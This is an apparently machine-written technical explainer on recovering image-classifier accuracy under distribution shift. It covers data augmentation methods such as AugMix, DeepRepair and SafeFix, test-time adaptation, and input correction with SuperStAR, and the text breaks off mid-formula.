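# Data augmentation and input correction for deployed classifiers that meet shifted data

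## Why accuracy falls after deployment and how it can be recovered

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers usually make one by training a neural network, which means feeding it labelled examples and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions match the labels. They then measure its accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct, on labelled examples kept out of training. This measurement is a good estimate of accuracy after deployment only if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning that the same kinds of input appear with the same probabilities. Deployed classifiers often receive inputs from a different distribution, and their accuracy falls.

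Suppose a classifier sorts microscope images of cells into cancerous and benign, and all its training images came from one group of hospitals. Images from those hospitals are its source data. A hospital outside the group then installs the classifier. This hospital's equipment may stain cell images differently, an example from *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021). If so, its images are shifted data. They show the same kinds of cells, with the same kinds of correct labels, but in different colours, and a network that learned to rely on the old colours can misclassify them.

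The shift need not be visible. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that is a standard test of image classifiers. They copied the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site, similar upload dates and the same instructions to paid labellers. ResNet-152, a widely used image network, scored 78.3% on the original test images and 67.0% on the new ones. The 11-point gap is too large to be chance, because a sample of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point. Years of tuning against the old test set don't explain it either, because such tuning should have hurt the newest networks most, and newer networks lost less. The remaining explanation is a difference between the two distributions. When Recht and colleagues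 kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the original scores came back almost exactly, so slightly harder images had lowered the accuracy of these networks (all from 2018 or earlier) by about 10 percentage points.

### Inputs, class frequencies and meanings

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its true label. Their joint distribution factors in two ways,

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y),$$

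and each kind of shift changes one factor while another stays put.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$, the rule that connects an input to its label, stays the same. The new stain, fog on a camera lens and a change of lighting are all examples. *Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) contrasts this with concept shift, in which the labelling process itself changes. If pathologists broaden their definition of malignancy, some images that used to count as benign now count as cancerous, although the images are the same. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey, gives the stock market as another example of concept shift, because the relation between the variables can change suddenly and sometimes permanently. The survey also lists label shift, or prior-probability shift, which is a change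 in the class frequencies $p(y)$. For example, a cancer clinic sends in a higher proportion of malignant samples than a screening programme does, but malignant cells look the same in both.

Label shift can lower accuracy without making any single image harder to classify. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of benign images and 70% of cancerous ones. If 10% of images are cancerous, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. If 40% are cancerous, its accuracy drops to 85%.

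Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the training data) and input correction (changing an input before classification so that it resembles source data) are both remedies for covariate shift. Neither helps much with label shift alone, because the images don't need repair. The usual remedy for label shift is to adjust the classifier's output probabilities to the new label frequencies, a form of prediction correction that, like input correction, leaves the weights unchanged. None of these methods can fix concept shift, because altering an image can't show that its label has changed. The classifier has to be trained on new labels.

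Real deployments mix the three. The cancer clinic may well have a different scanner too.

### The two routes, defined

Both routes rest on the idea of a transformation that leaves the label unchanged. *DC4L* (Lin, Jang and colleagues, 2023) calls a transformation $T$ semantic-preserving if $C^*(T(x)) = C^*(x)$ for every $x$, where $C^*(x)$ is the true label of $x$. A corruption, such as noise, blur or fog, is a semantic-preserving transformation that also degrades the input. Corrupting images from the source distribution $D$ produces a new distribution, $D_T$. The error of a classifier $C$ on a distribution is the probability that $C(x) \neq C^*(x)$ for an $x$ drawn from it, and this error is higher on $D_T$ than on $D$.

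Augmentation widens the training distribution until, with luck, it covers $D_T$. Wiles and colleagues treat every image as having several attributes, one of which is the label, while the others are nuisances such as the hospital it came from. Writing $a$ for the whole set of attributes, the augmented training distribution is

$$p_{\text{aug}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{reweight}} + \alpha\,\hat{p}(x \mid a)\,p(a).$$

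The first term stands for the real training images, resampled so that rare combinations of attributes appear more often. The second stands for synthetic images from a generative model $\hat{p}(x \mid a)$, which can produce, for example, a malignant cell with the other hospital's stain. The fraction $\alpha$ sets how much of the training data is synthetic. Most augmentation in practice is cruder. Developers pick alterations by hand, as with AugMix, which trains on distorted copies of each image. The gain depends on how well those alterations imitate the true variation.

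Why should widening help? Friedman and Chowers offer a simple picture. Call the region of possible images that a distribution covers its support. They define the intensity of a shift as

$$\mathcal{I} = 1 - \frac{|\text{supp}(p_{\text{train}}) \cap \text{supp}(p_{\text{shift}})|}{|\text{supp}(p_{\text{shift}})|},$$

the share of the shifted region that training never reached. If a quarter of it lies outside the training region, the intensity is 0.25. Augmentation enlarges the training region, so the intensity shrinks although the shifted data have not moved. They tested this on images from a generative model, which let them set the overlap themselves. Augmented training made every network they tried more robust, but a drop of around 10% remained. They put forward the support explanation as a possible one only, and it does ignore how densely images fill the region. Five training images with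 a certain stain are not as good as fifty thousand.

Input correction works in the opposite direction and maps shifted data back towards the source distribution. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, a correction is a chain of semantic-preserving transformations, $I_k = T_k \circ \dots \circ T_1$, and the aim is to choose the chain that minimises

$$R(I_k) = \text{err}(D_{I_k \circ T}) - \text{err}(D),$$

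the extra error that remains after correction. They prove that $R(I_k) \le \alpha\, d_{TV}(D, D_{I_k \circ T})$, where this $\alpha$ is a constant no greater than 1 (it has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ above) and $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of images. So if corrected images come within a distance of 0.05 of source images, the classifier makes at most 5 points more errors on them than on source data. Nobody needs to know how the classifier works for this to hold.

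The definition requires a correction to preserve the label because the bound counts mistakes against the label of the corrected image. A correction that replaced each shifted image with a random source image would reduce the distance to zero and satisfy the bound, but it would be useless. A small distance is therefore evidence of success only if the correction has kept the content of each image. Correction is also limited because $T$ generally has no inverse. Blur, for example, merges neighbouring pixels, and no later step can know for certain what they were, so Lin and colleagues aim for partial recovery.

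For someone with a system already in service, the most important difference is that augmentation changes the classifier's weights, while input correction leaves them fixed. Retraining with augmented data produces a different classifier, which may also behave differently on source data, so its owner has to test it again. A trained classifier whose weights stay fixed is called a frozen classifier. Its earlier test results still apply to it, but they don't cover the corrector placed in front of it, and a bad corrector can spoil a good image.

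A third option, test-time model adaptation, updates a classifier's weights or statistics on unlabelled data while it is in use. Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2021, computes the entropy of the predictions for each batch of inputs, $-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)$, which is low when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class. It then adjusts the scales and offsets in the network's normalisation layers, a small set of weights, to lower that entropy. The changes accumulate from batch to batch. MEMO, which Zhang, Levine and Finn introduced the same year, works on a single input. It makes many altered copies, adjusts the weights so that the predictions for the copies agree, classifies the input, and then resets the weights. Neither method needs the original training data. However, a confident prediction can still be wrong, and with Tent the mistakes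 compound. When Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, ran Tent through one kind of corruption after another without a reset, accuracy fell towards 0% after the first three, even on unaltered images. Their own method, EATA, avoided this collapse by skipping the inputs on which the classifier is least certain and penalising changes to important weights. All of these methods still replace the tested weights, either permanently or for a single prediction, so none of them keeps the classifier frozen.

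### ImageNet-C and its severity levels

Most of the experiments that compare these remedies use one benchmark, ImageNet-C, the work of Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 types of corruption by program:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
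- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the same 50,000 photographs. Developers can tune their methods on four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). Some later papers include these and report on 19 types, so two "ImageNet-C averages" may not cover the same corruptions.

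The benchmark's rules allow researchers to train on other distortions, such as uniform noise, but not on the test corruptions, because doing so would overstate how well a classifier copes with corruptions that are new to it.

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a classifier $f$ on a corruption type $c$ by its corruption error,

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

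where $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$ and AlexNet is an early image network that serves as the yardstick. The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50, the network in many of these experiments, has an mCE of 76.7%. This does not mean that it gets 76.7% of the images wrong. It means that, averaged over the types, its error is 76.7% of AlexNet's.

Papers that report plain accuracy can mislead in a different way. The severity levels run "from negligible to pulverizing", as Hendrycks and Dietterich put it, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which levels it covers. The accuracies below are calculated from the error rates that Niu and colleagues list for an ordinary ResNet-50. The first row averages over all 15 corruption types.

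| Accuracy of ResNet-50 (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruption types | 60.6 | 49.8 | 39.7 | 27.7 | 18.0 | 39.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 59.4 | 46.2 | 27.6 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 29.3 |
| Brightness | 74.0 | 72.4 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 68.0 |

Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered source data, is about 76% for this network. Untreated, the network scores 18.0% at level 5 and 39.2% averaged over all levels. Tent reaches about 42.6% at level 5, a gain of nearly 25 points over the untreated network at that level. Comparing Tent's score with the 39.2% average would make the gain look like only three points. Mixing the two measures can also make a weak method with an all-level average of 40% appear to beat a strong one tested at level 5. Lin and colleagues average over five levels in their main results, while the main comparison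 of Niu and colleagues is at level 5, so those two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Level 5 is arguably a strange test. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representation of an image, leaves it out because the damage often hides the object. When the object can't be seen, a wrong answer is weak evidence of a fault in the classifier, and no remedy can be expected to fix it.

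### What to check before choosing a route

The first step is to label a sample of deployment data, because without one there is no way to know whether accuracy has fallen. The classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute, as Tent's collapse suggests. The sample should be random, because if staff label only the cases that looked suspicious, the measured accuracy will be too low.

A few hundred labels are enough for a rough answer. For a measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ random inputs, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 400 labels and 70% accuracy this is

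$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400}} \approx 0.045,$$

or plus and minus 4.5 points, so the true accuracy plausibly lies anywhere between 65.5% and 74.5%. If the classifier scored 90% on source data, the drop is beyond doubt. If it scored 73%, there may be no drop. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, and a margin of one point takes about 8,000.

The same 400 inputs give a more precise estimate when used to measure whether a remedy helps, provided that the system classifies all of them both with and without it. Only the inputs on which the two versions differ then affect the comparison. Suppose a correction turns 32 wrong answers into right ones and 12 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.2 points, so the gain is probably real. If each version were tested on a separate sample of 400, the margin would be over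 6 points, and the same gain could be due to chance.

The labels also show whether the class frequencies have changed. If a class made up 10% of the source data, 400 random inputs should contain about 40 members of it, plus or minus 12. Sixty would be strong evidence of a change. A chi-squared test checks all the classes together, but it needs several expected members of each, so 400 labels would be far too few for a thousand classes. Accuracy within each class helps identify the kind of shift. If it has held steady while the frequencies changed, the problem is label shift, which filters and altered training images don't address. A fall within classes suggests covariate shift or concept shift. To distinguish between these, a labeller can relabel some of the old source images. If the new labels disagree with the old ones, the meaning of the classes has changed.

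If the inputs have changed, someone has to find out how. Often the quickest way is to ask what is new at the site, such as a scanner, a staining supplier or a compression setting. If nobody knows, summary statistics help. Lin and colleagues' system chooses among several corrections using only the average brightness, standard deviation and entropy of a set of images (entropy here measures how irregular the pixel values are). But some shifts involve no identifiable distortion. The second ImageNet test set differed from the first in having slightly harder photographs, with no added fog or noise, and it is unclear what a corrector would have done to them.

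An alteration may be impossible to undo even when its type is known. Brightening can mostly reverse a uniform darkening, except where pixels have already reached black. Blur is much harder to undo, and the check in SuperStAR, the correction system of Lin and colleagues, rejects most blurred images as unsuitable for correction. Augmentation can still help, because a network trained on blurred images can learn to rely on the outlines and colours that survive. Correction and augmentation both fail only when the image no longer contains the evidence for its label, and then the money is better spent on the camera.

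Lin and colleagues base their method on the observation that natural shifts persist over time, so snow that degrades one video frame will also degrade the next. A system can then gather a set of images, estimate one correction and apply it to everything that follows. When the alteration varies from input to input, a correction that suits the average image may suit almost no individual image. Niu and colleagues found a similar problem with adaptation. On a stream that mixed all 15 corruption types at level 5, Tent cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to 2.3%, although it had more than doubled average accuracy when it adapted to one type at a time. Such mixed inputs call for either a correction that treats each input separately or augmentation, which requires no estimation during deployment.

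## Retraining on augmented data

Because data augmentation does its work before deployment, the developer has to guess in advance what the alterations will be.

### The procedure

The developer first chooses the alterations, which must leave the label unchanged. Which ones do depends on the task. Mirroring a photo of a dog doesn't change its label, but mirroring a "b" turns it into a "d". *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bird that can look like a different class of bird after an alteration swaps its colours.

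The alterations should also be varied, because a network can memorise the ones it sees without learning to handle others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on some kinds of blur failed on other kinds, and even on the same kind with different settings. If images at the deployment site have a known fault, the training set should include examples of it. The ImageNet-C rule against training on the test corruptions applies only to the benchmark. A hospital that knows its scanner blurs images can train on blur, as long as it keeps some of its own images out of training for the final test.

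The developer then chooses how strongly to alter the images. Weak alterations teach the network little, and very strong ones erase the evidence for the label. Developers usually draw the strength at random from a range, so one copy of an image might be rotated by 2° and the next by −15°. A sensible upper limit is the point at which a person who knows the task can no longer name the object. Below that limit, the developer has to compare settings on held-out images, which can take a while. Hendrycks and colleagues tried 30 settings for one rival method, which fills random patches of the image with noise.

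The developer then either retrains the network from scratch or fine-tunes it by continuing to train from its existing weights. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, recommend keeping the architecture, loss, optimiser and training augmentations the same in the original training and any later repair. Following this advice means adding new alterations to the old ones rather than replacing them. It is also worth training a control, a second network that gets the same extra training without the new alterations. If the control improves just as much, the improvement came from the extra training rather than the alterations.

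Finally, the developer should test the new classifier on the original test set and on the labelled deployment sample. They should compare the old and new classifiers class by class as well as overall, because if a class makes up 1% of the images and loses 20 points of accuracy, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. They should also count the inputs that the old classifier got right and the new one gets wrong.

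### How AugMix works

AugMix makes varied copies of an image without letting them drift too far from the original. For each copy, the program

1. builds three chains, each consisting of one to three simple operations picked at random, such as rotating, shifting, shearing or posterising (rounding the brightness to a few levels)
2. applies each chain separately to the original image
3. averages the three results with random weights
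4. blends that average with the original in a random proportion.

As a formula,

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}}).$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and come from a Dirichlet distribution, while $m$ lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a Beta distribution. Both distributions are uniform by default.

Take a photograph of a dog and follow one bright pixel, with a value of 200 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The first chain rotates the photograph by 10° and posterises it. A slightly darker patch of fur now falls on this pixel, with a value of 176. The second chain shifts the photograph sideways, so the pixel shows background, at 90. The third solarises it, which inverts bright pixels, giving 255 − 200 = 55. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is

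$$0.5 \times 176 + 0.3 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 55 = 126,$$

and with $m = 0.4$ the final value is $0.4 \times 200 + 0.6 \times 126 \approx 156$. The same proportions apply to every pixel. The result is a ghostly overlay made up of 40% original, 30% rotated copy, 18% shifted copy and 12% solarised copy. A person would still see a dog.

AugMix makes two such copies of every training image and adds a penalty to the training loss when the network's predictions for the three versions disagree:

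$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_{\text{augmix1}};\, p_{\text{augmix2}}).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, computed only on the original image. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. It is the average, over the three predictions $p$, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\text{KL}[p \,\|\, M] = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{M(y)}$, where $M$ is the mean of the three predictions. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

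Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the original photograph a 0.9 probability of being a dog, one copy 0.7 and the other 0.5. Then $M$ is 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for the other class. The three divergences are 0.116, 0 and 0.087. The penalty is their mean, about 0.068, before multiplying by $\lambda$. It would be zero if all three predictions agreed, so training pushes the network to rely on features that the distortions leave intact.

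Hendrycks and colleagues measured what each ingredient contributes by training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and testing it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the fifteen ImageNet-C corruption types to those photographs. With ordinary training, the error on corrupted images was 26.9%. Random chains alone reduced it to 17.0%, and adding the disagreement penalty reduced it to 14.7%. Mixing the chains without the penalty gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the variety that random chains add, which is also the easiest ingredient to copy.

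On ImageNet, AugMix reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4% and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. (The 76.7% given earlier for ResNet-50 comes from a different training run, so 80.6% is the fair baseline here.) To avoid overlap with the test corruptions, Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, and used no noise or blur. Corruption error still fell on all fifteen types, by between 7 and 21 points. A version of AutoAugment, which searches for a good combination of operations, did better on pixelated images, with a corruption error of 57% against 69% for AugMix, so it might have been the better choice for a site whose only problem is low resolution.

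### DeepAugment, NoisyMix and PuzzleMix

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced in 2020, randomly disturbs the weights and internal signals of an image-to-image network, such as one built for compression, and passes each training image through it. The resulting images are recognisable but have odd textures and smears that would be hard to program by hand. Because DeepAugment only produces training images, developers can combine it with AugMix.

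PuzzleMix and NoisyMix build on Mixup, which blends two different training images and their labels in the same proportion, so a blend of 60% dog and 40% cat gets the label "60% dog, 40% cat". Plain blending can obscure the important parts of both images. PuzzleMix (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) estimates which regions matter most for classification and arranges the combined image to keep them visible. NoisyMix (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) blends images inside the network's layers as well as at the input, adds random noise, and penalises disagreement between altered copies much as AugMix does.

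Blending images from different classes is riskier than blending copies of one image, because a mixture of a dog and a cat may resemble some third animal. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied AugMix on top of Mixup, the error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 11.2% to 13.3%, and they suggest such mixtures as a possible reason. Averaged over four networks, Mixup alone cut the error from 29.0% to 23.5%, while AugMix cut it to 12.5%.

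### Copying the look of collected failures

All of these methods use alterations that someone chose without looking at the deployment data. Once a classifier is in service, its mistakes show what those data look like, and developers can retrain it to correct them. Software engineers call this repair, or model fixing.

*DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) does this with style transfer, which redraws one image with the colours and textures of another. Given a misclassified foggy photograph and a clear training photograph of a dog, it produces a foggy photograph of the dog, so the developer doesn't need to know how to simulate fog. The algorithm takes only the style from the collected images, so they don't need class labels, although the developer must know that the classifier got them wrong.

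DeepRepair adds style transfer to AugMix's operations and keeps its mixing and disagreement penalty. It sorts the collected failures into five clusters by visual similarity and chooses style references from them, giving preference to images near the centre of each cluster. The first operation in a chain may be a style transfer from one of these images, but the second and third are always ordinary operations such as rotation. Limiting style transfer to the first operation saves time, because style transfer is slow, and reduces overfitting to the collected failures.

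Yu and colleagues tested DeepRepair on CIFAR-10 with the same fifteen types of corruption as ImageNet-C. For each type, they gathered all the corrupted images a network misclassified, gave 1,000 of them to the repair method and tested on the rest. They compared DeepRepair with four augmentation methods (AugMix, Mixup, CutMix and Cutout) and two repair methods (SENSEI and Few-Shot) on three networks. The table gives the results for five of the fifteen types.

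| Accuracy on former failures (%) | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Frost | Contrast | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet, AugMix | 36.2 | 47.9 | 41.8 | 29.9 | 40.4 |
| AllConvNet, DeepRepair | 55.2 | 69.0 | 63.9 | 34.9 | 46.1 |
| DenseNet, AugMix | 48.2 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 58.4 | 54.7 |
| DenseNet, DeepRepair | 61.5 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 63.4 |
| WideResNet, AugMix | 65.6 | 79.4 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 65.6 |
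| WideResNet, DeepRepair | 67.8 | 75.0 | 74.1 | 64.5 | 65.0 |

The unrepaired network scores exactly 0% on this test because the test contains only images it got wrong, whereas random guessing among ten classes would score about 10%. SENSEI and Few-Shot mostly scored between 5% and 20%, so DeepRepair's wide lead over them means little. Its only serious rival was AugMix, which it led by 55.2% to 38.6% on AllConvNet and by 63.7% to 56.9% on DenseNet, averaged over all fifteen types. On WideResNet, DeepRepair had no lead, and AugMix did better on at least eight types. Yu and colleagues conclude that AugMix suits more elaborate networks and that DeepRepair is more consistent. The results could equally mean that knowing the failures helps less as the network gets better at using generic alterations.

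The test data also overlap with the repair data. Each test photograph appears at five levels of severity, so one version can be among the 1,000 repair images while another is in the test. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises DeepRepair, among others, for using test-set data in the repair. The overlap matters less for DeepRepair, which takes only the style of the repair images, than for baselines that trained on them directly. It would still be better to split the data by photograph in any repeat of the experiment.

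Clean accuracy did not suffer. It stayed the same or rose on all three networks, according to Yu and colleagues.

### Generating images of rare cases

A classifier may do badly on red-haired people because it saw few of them in training, even when image quality is good. Style transfer from the failures would not help here, but a generative model can make more examples. In *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, proposes attributes such as hair colour, and another assigns their values to every image. *SafeFix* then selects attribute values that cover less than 5% of the data and on which accuracy is at least one point below average. For each such value, an image generator edits existing training photographs, guided by their outlines, so that a black-haired person becomes red-haired and everything else stays much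 the same. A vision-language model then checks that the edit worked and that the original label still holds. Between 70% and 80% of the images pass, and the classifier retrains on these together with the original data.

One of the two tasks was to decide whether a person in a photograph is wearing lipstick. Adding 1,000 generated images to 80,000 real ones raised the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small image network, from 90.68% to 91.69%. Adding 10,000 gave about the same accuracy (91.71%). Editing real photographs and checking the generated images both contributed to the gain. Images generated from a text description alone gave 90.93%, adding the check raised this to 91.15%, and editing real photographs without the check gave 91.35%. On the second task, which had ten classes of everyday objects, adding 100 generated images raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 71.81% to 74.08%.

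The gains within the rare groups are less certain than they look. On the object task, accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.90% to 74.76%, but that is a difference of at most six images, because a rare group can cover at most 5% of the 2,600 validation images, or 130. For red-haired people in the lipstick task, correct answers rose from 559 to 567 out of 621. Chance differences between two training runs could easily produce changes of that size. Xu and colleagues also used the same validation set to find the weak groups and measure the improvement. Groups picked for their low scores tend to score higher the next time even if the model hasn't improved, so a fair test would have used a third set of images.

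Their most useful result may be a case where augmentation lowered accuracy. They generated red-haired faces for a different network, a CLIP model that was not especially weak on red hair, and its accuracy on red-haired people fell by 0.81%. The same network was weak on yellow hair, and generating yellow-haired faces raised its accuracy on that group by 5.14%. These groups are also small, but the results are a reason to measure where a network is weak before generating images.

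### What a repair can break

You et al. compared sixteen repair methods, including DeepRepair, on five datasets and networks of 8 to 249 layers. They kept the repair data separate from the test data and ran each method three times. Some methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network, usually on altered or newly selected data, while others edit only certain layers or neurons. The whole-network methods did best, but results were poor overall. Methods corrected more than 5% of the faults without lowering accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases, 10 of which involved whole-network methods.

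Methods that changed the network more corrected more faults but also caused more new ones. Editable Training, which retrains a network so that later corrections are easier, fixed 36.49% of faults but introduced errors on 12.39% of inputs. For a network that starts at 65.5% accuracy, as one in the study did, fixing 36.49% of the 34.5% it got wrong would gain 12.6 points, while the new errors would lose 12.4. Its accuracy would barely change, but it would make different mistakes. That can be worse than no repair, because people who work with a classifier learn where not to trust it. You and colleagues give the example of doctors who know the old system's weaknesses and do not expect the new ones.

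DeepRepair was among the methods that introduced the fewest errors, on an average of 0.48% of inputs, but it hardly changed accuracy. Accuracy went from 97.90% to 98.01% on handwritten digits, from 90.33% to 90.30% on faces, and from 65.54% to 65.53% on a mixed set of colour and greyscale photographs. These results are consistent with its large gains on corrupted images, because You and colleagues took their failures from ordinary test images, which have no fog or noise for DeepRepair to copy.

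They also measured adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to small changes that an attacker designs to cause errors, and fairness between groups. HUDD, which retrains on failures selected as typical, reduced adversarial robustness on every dataset. Most methods had little effect on fairness, with a few large exceptions in both directions. One mitigation is to run the old network alongside the repaired one and average their predictions. In the example that You and colleagues report in detail, this and similar combinations reduced all the measured side effects while accuracy stayed fairly high.

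### Signs that augmentation has gone wrong

Training on too narrow a range of alterations reduces errors on inputs that resemble them but barely changes the error rate on others. For example, in the ImageNet tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, the method that fills patches with noise reduced ResNet-50's corruption error by 12 points on each of the three noise types, but by only 3 on motion blur and not at all on fog. A developer can check for this problem by leaving one type of alteration out of training and then testing on it.

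Augmentation that reduces error on corrupted images can increase error on clean ones. Training on stylised images, which repaint photographs with the textures of paintings, reduced the mean corruption error to 73.3% in the same tests but raised the clean error from 23.9% to 27.2%. Combining stylised images with AugMix gave the lowest mean corruption error, 64.9%, with a clean error of 25.2%. Whether the lower corruption error justifies the higher clean error depends on how many of the deployed inputs are corrupted. Clean accuracy alone is also not enough to judge an augmentation method. Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, lowered the clean error on CIFAR-10 from 5.4% to 4.9%, averaged over four networks, but raised the error on corrupted images from 29.0% to 30.2%.

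Augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported in 2022 that random cropping, one of the most common alterations, reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%. Cropping may remove the detail that separates one class from a similar one. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the affected classes were ambiguous, often appeared together in one photograph, or differed only in fine detail. Better labels explained many of the drops, but not all. Using different alterations for the affected classes recovered some of the accuracy.

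A drop in accuracy on a single class is hard to measure when the class has few test images. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so at 70% accuracy the margin of error for one class is about 13 points. Among a thousand classes, some will appear to drop sharply by chance. When a class shows a large drop, it is sensible to collect more images of that class and test again before changing the training.

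Published results can also mislead, because repair studies often leave out strong general augmentation. SafeFix was compared only with methods that add generated images, so its results can't show whether AugMix, which needs no image generator, would have done as well on the same tasks. The comparison by You and colleagues covered only repair methods from software engineering and left new training methods for later work. DeepRepair's comparison included AugMix, and DeepRepair's advantage disappeared on the strongest network. An older habit in the field is to count the faults a method finds without checking whether the classifier improves. Ghamizi and colleagues examined 30 papers on testing neural networks, all from 2018 to 2022. Of these, 21 showed no improvement in the classifier, and none measured improvement on data from a different distribution.

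### Networks that start from pretrained weights

Most of the experiments above trained small networks from scratch. Developers now often fine-tune a network that was pretrained on a much larger collection of images. Such a network may already tolerate many of the variations that augmentation is meant to prepare it for.

In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on five datasets with naturally shifted test data. One of these datasets, Camelyon, is a real version of the hospital example. The network learns to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and is tested on images from another. With the dataset's usual pretrained network, a DenseNet, accuracy at the new hospital was 70.8% without augmentation, 82.0% with a standard set of random alterations and 91.8% with Mixup. Augmentation therefore raised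 accuracy by up to 21 points, even though the network was pretrained.

With better pretraining, the choice of augmentation mattered much less. A vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs reached 93.7% accuracy with standard alterations and 94.4% with Mixup. Averaged over the seven networks, accuracy was 91.1% with standard alterations and 90.6% with Mixup. One of them, a ResNet-50, reached 85.5% with standard alterations but only 78.9% with Mixup, although its results varied widely between runs. Liu and colleagues did not report results for these seven networks without augmentation, so the figures can't show how much augmentation helped them.

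The benefit also depends on the data. When the DenseNet classified land use in satellite images, standard alterations left its accuracy in the region of the world where it was least accurate unchanged at 34.8%, while Mixup raised it to 36.8%.

The SafeFix results don't show whether repair helps pretrained networks. Xu and colleagues state that all their networks started from random weights, but this is hard to reconcile with their vision transformer's score of 97.46% on the object task before any repair, after training on only 10,400 images. A study by You and colleagues included one pretrained network, a DenseNet for ImageNet, which was the hardest to repair. A method that had fixed over 70% of the faults in a small digit classifier reduced this network's accuracy by more than 10%, while gentler fine-tuning methods such as DeepRepair did no serious damage.

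The networks in both studies are small compared with the pretrained models of 2026, so these gains may not carry over. A developer who fine-tunes a current model can check with one extra run that uses only the standard alterations, then measure how much a stronger method improves on it.

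## Correcting inputs with selected transformations

Input correction is easiest when someone understands the fault. An engineer can then add one fixed operation, such as brightening every photograph from a camera that underexposes them. When the fault is unknown or varies, a program has to choose the operation from a list that might include denoising, contrast adjustment and rotation.

Such a program needs something that proposes operations, a score for the results and a rule for stopping. The score is the difficult part, because the program doesn't have the true label and the classifier's confidence is unreliable. Most of the methods below instead measure how closely the corrected input resembles normal data.

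### SuperStAR: one sequence of filters for a batch

SuperStAR (Lin et al., final version 2024) takes a batch of images from the deployment site and searches for one sequence of operations that suits them all. Its library for ImageNet-C has eight entries: four denoising filters, three settings of a local contrast adjustment, and "do nothing". Each operation is deliberately weak, so that no single step can ruin an image and several steps can be applied when the noise is heavy.

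A small neural network, called the policy, picks the operations. It never sees the images. The program converts each one to greyscale, applies a wavelet transform (which separates coarse from fine detail) and computes the average brightness $B$, the standard deviation $S$ and the entropy $E$. The policy receives only the averages of these three numbers over the batch $V_c$:

$$F_R(V_c) = \frac{1}{|V_c|}\sum_{x \in V_c} \big[B(x),\, S(x),\, E(x)\big]^\top.$$

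Noise, for example, raises the entropy. With so little to look at, the policy learns quickly, in about 1,600 practice runs.

It learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying operations and receiving a reward for each. Nobody knows in advance what the deployment site will do to the images, so the policy practises on substitute corruptions, namely uniform noise and a change to the brightness curve. After each operation, the reward is

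$$R = -W(V, V_t) + \lambda\, L(V_0, V_{t+1}),$$

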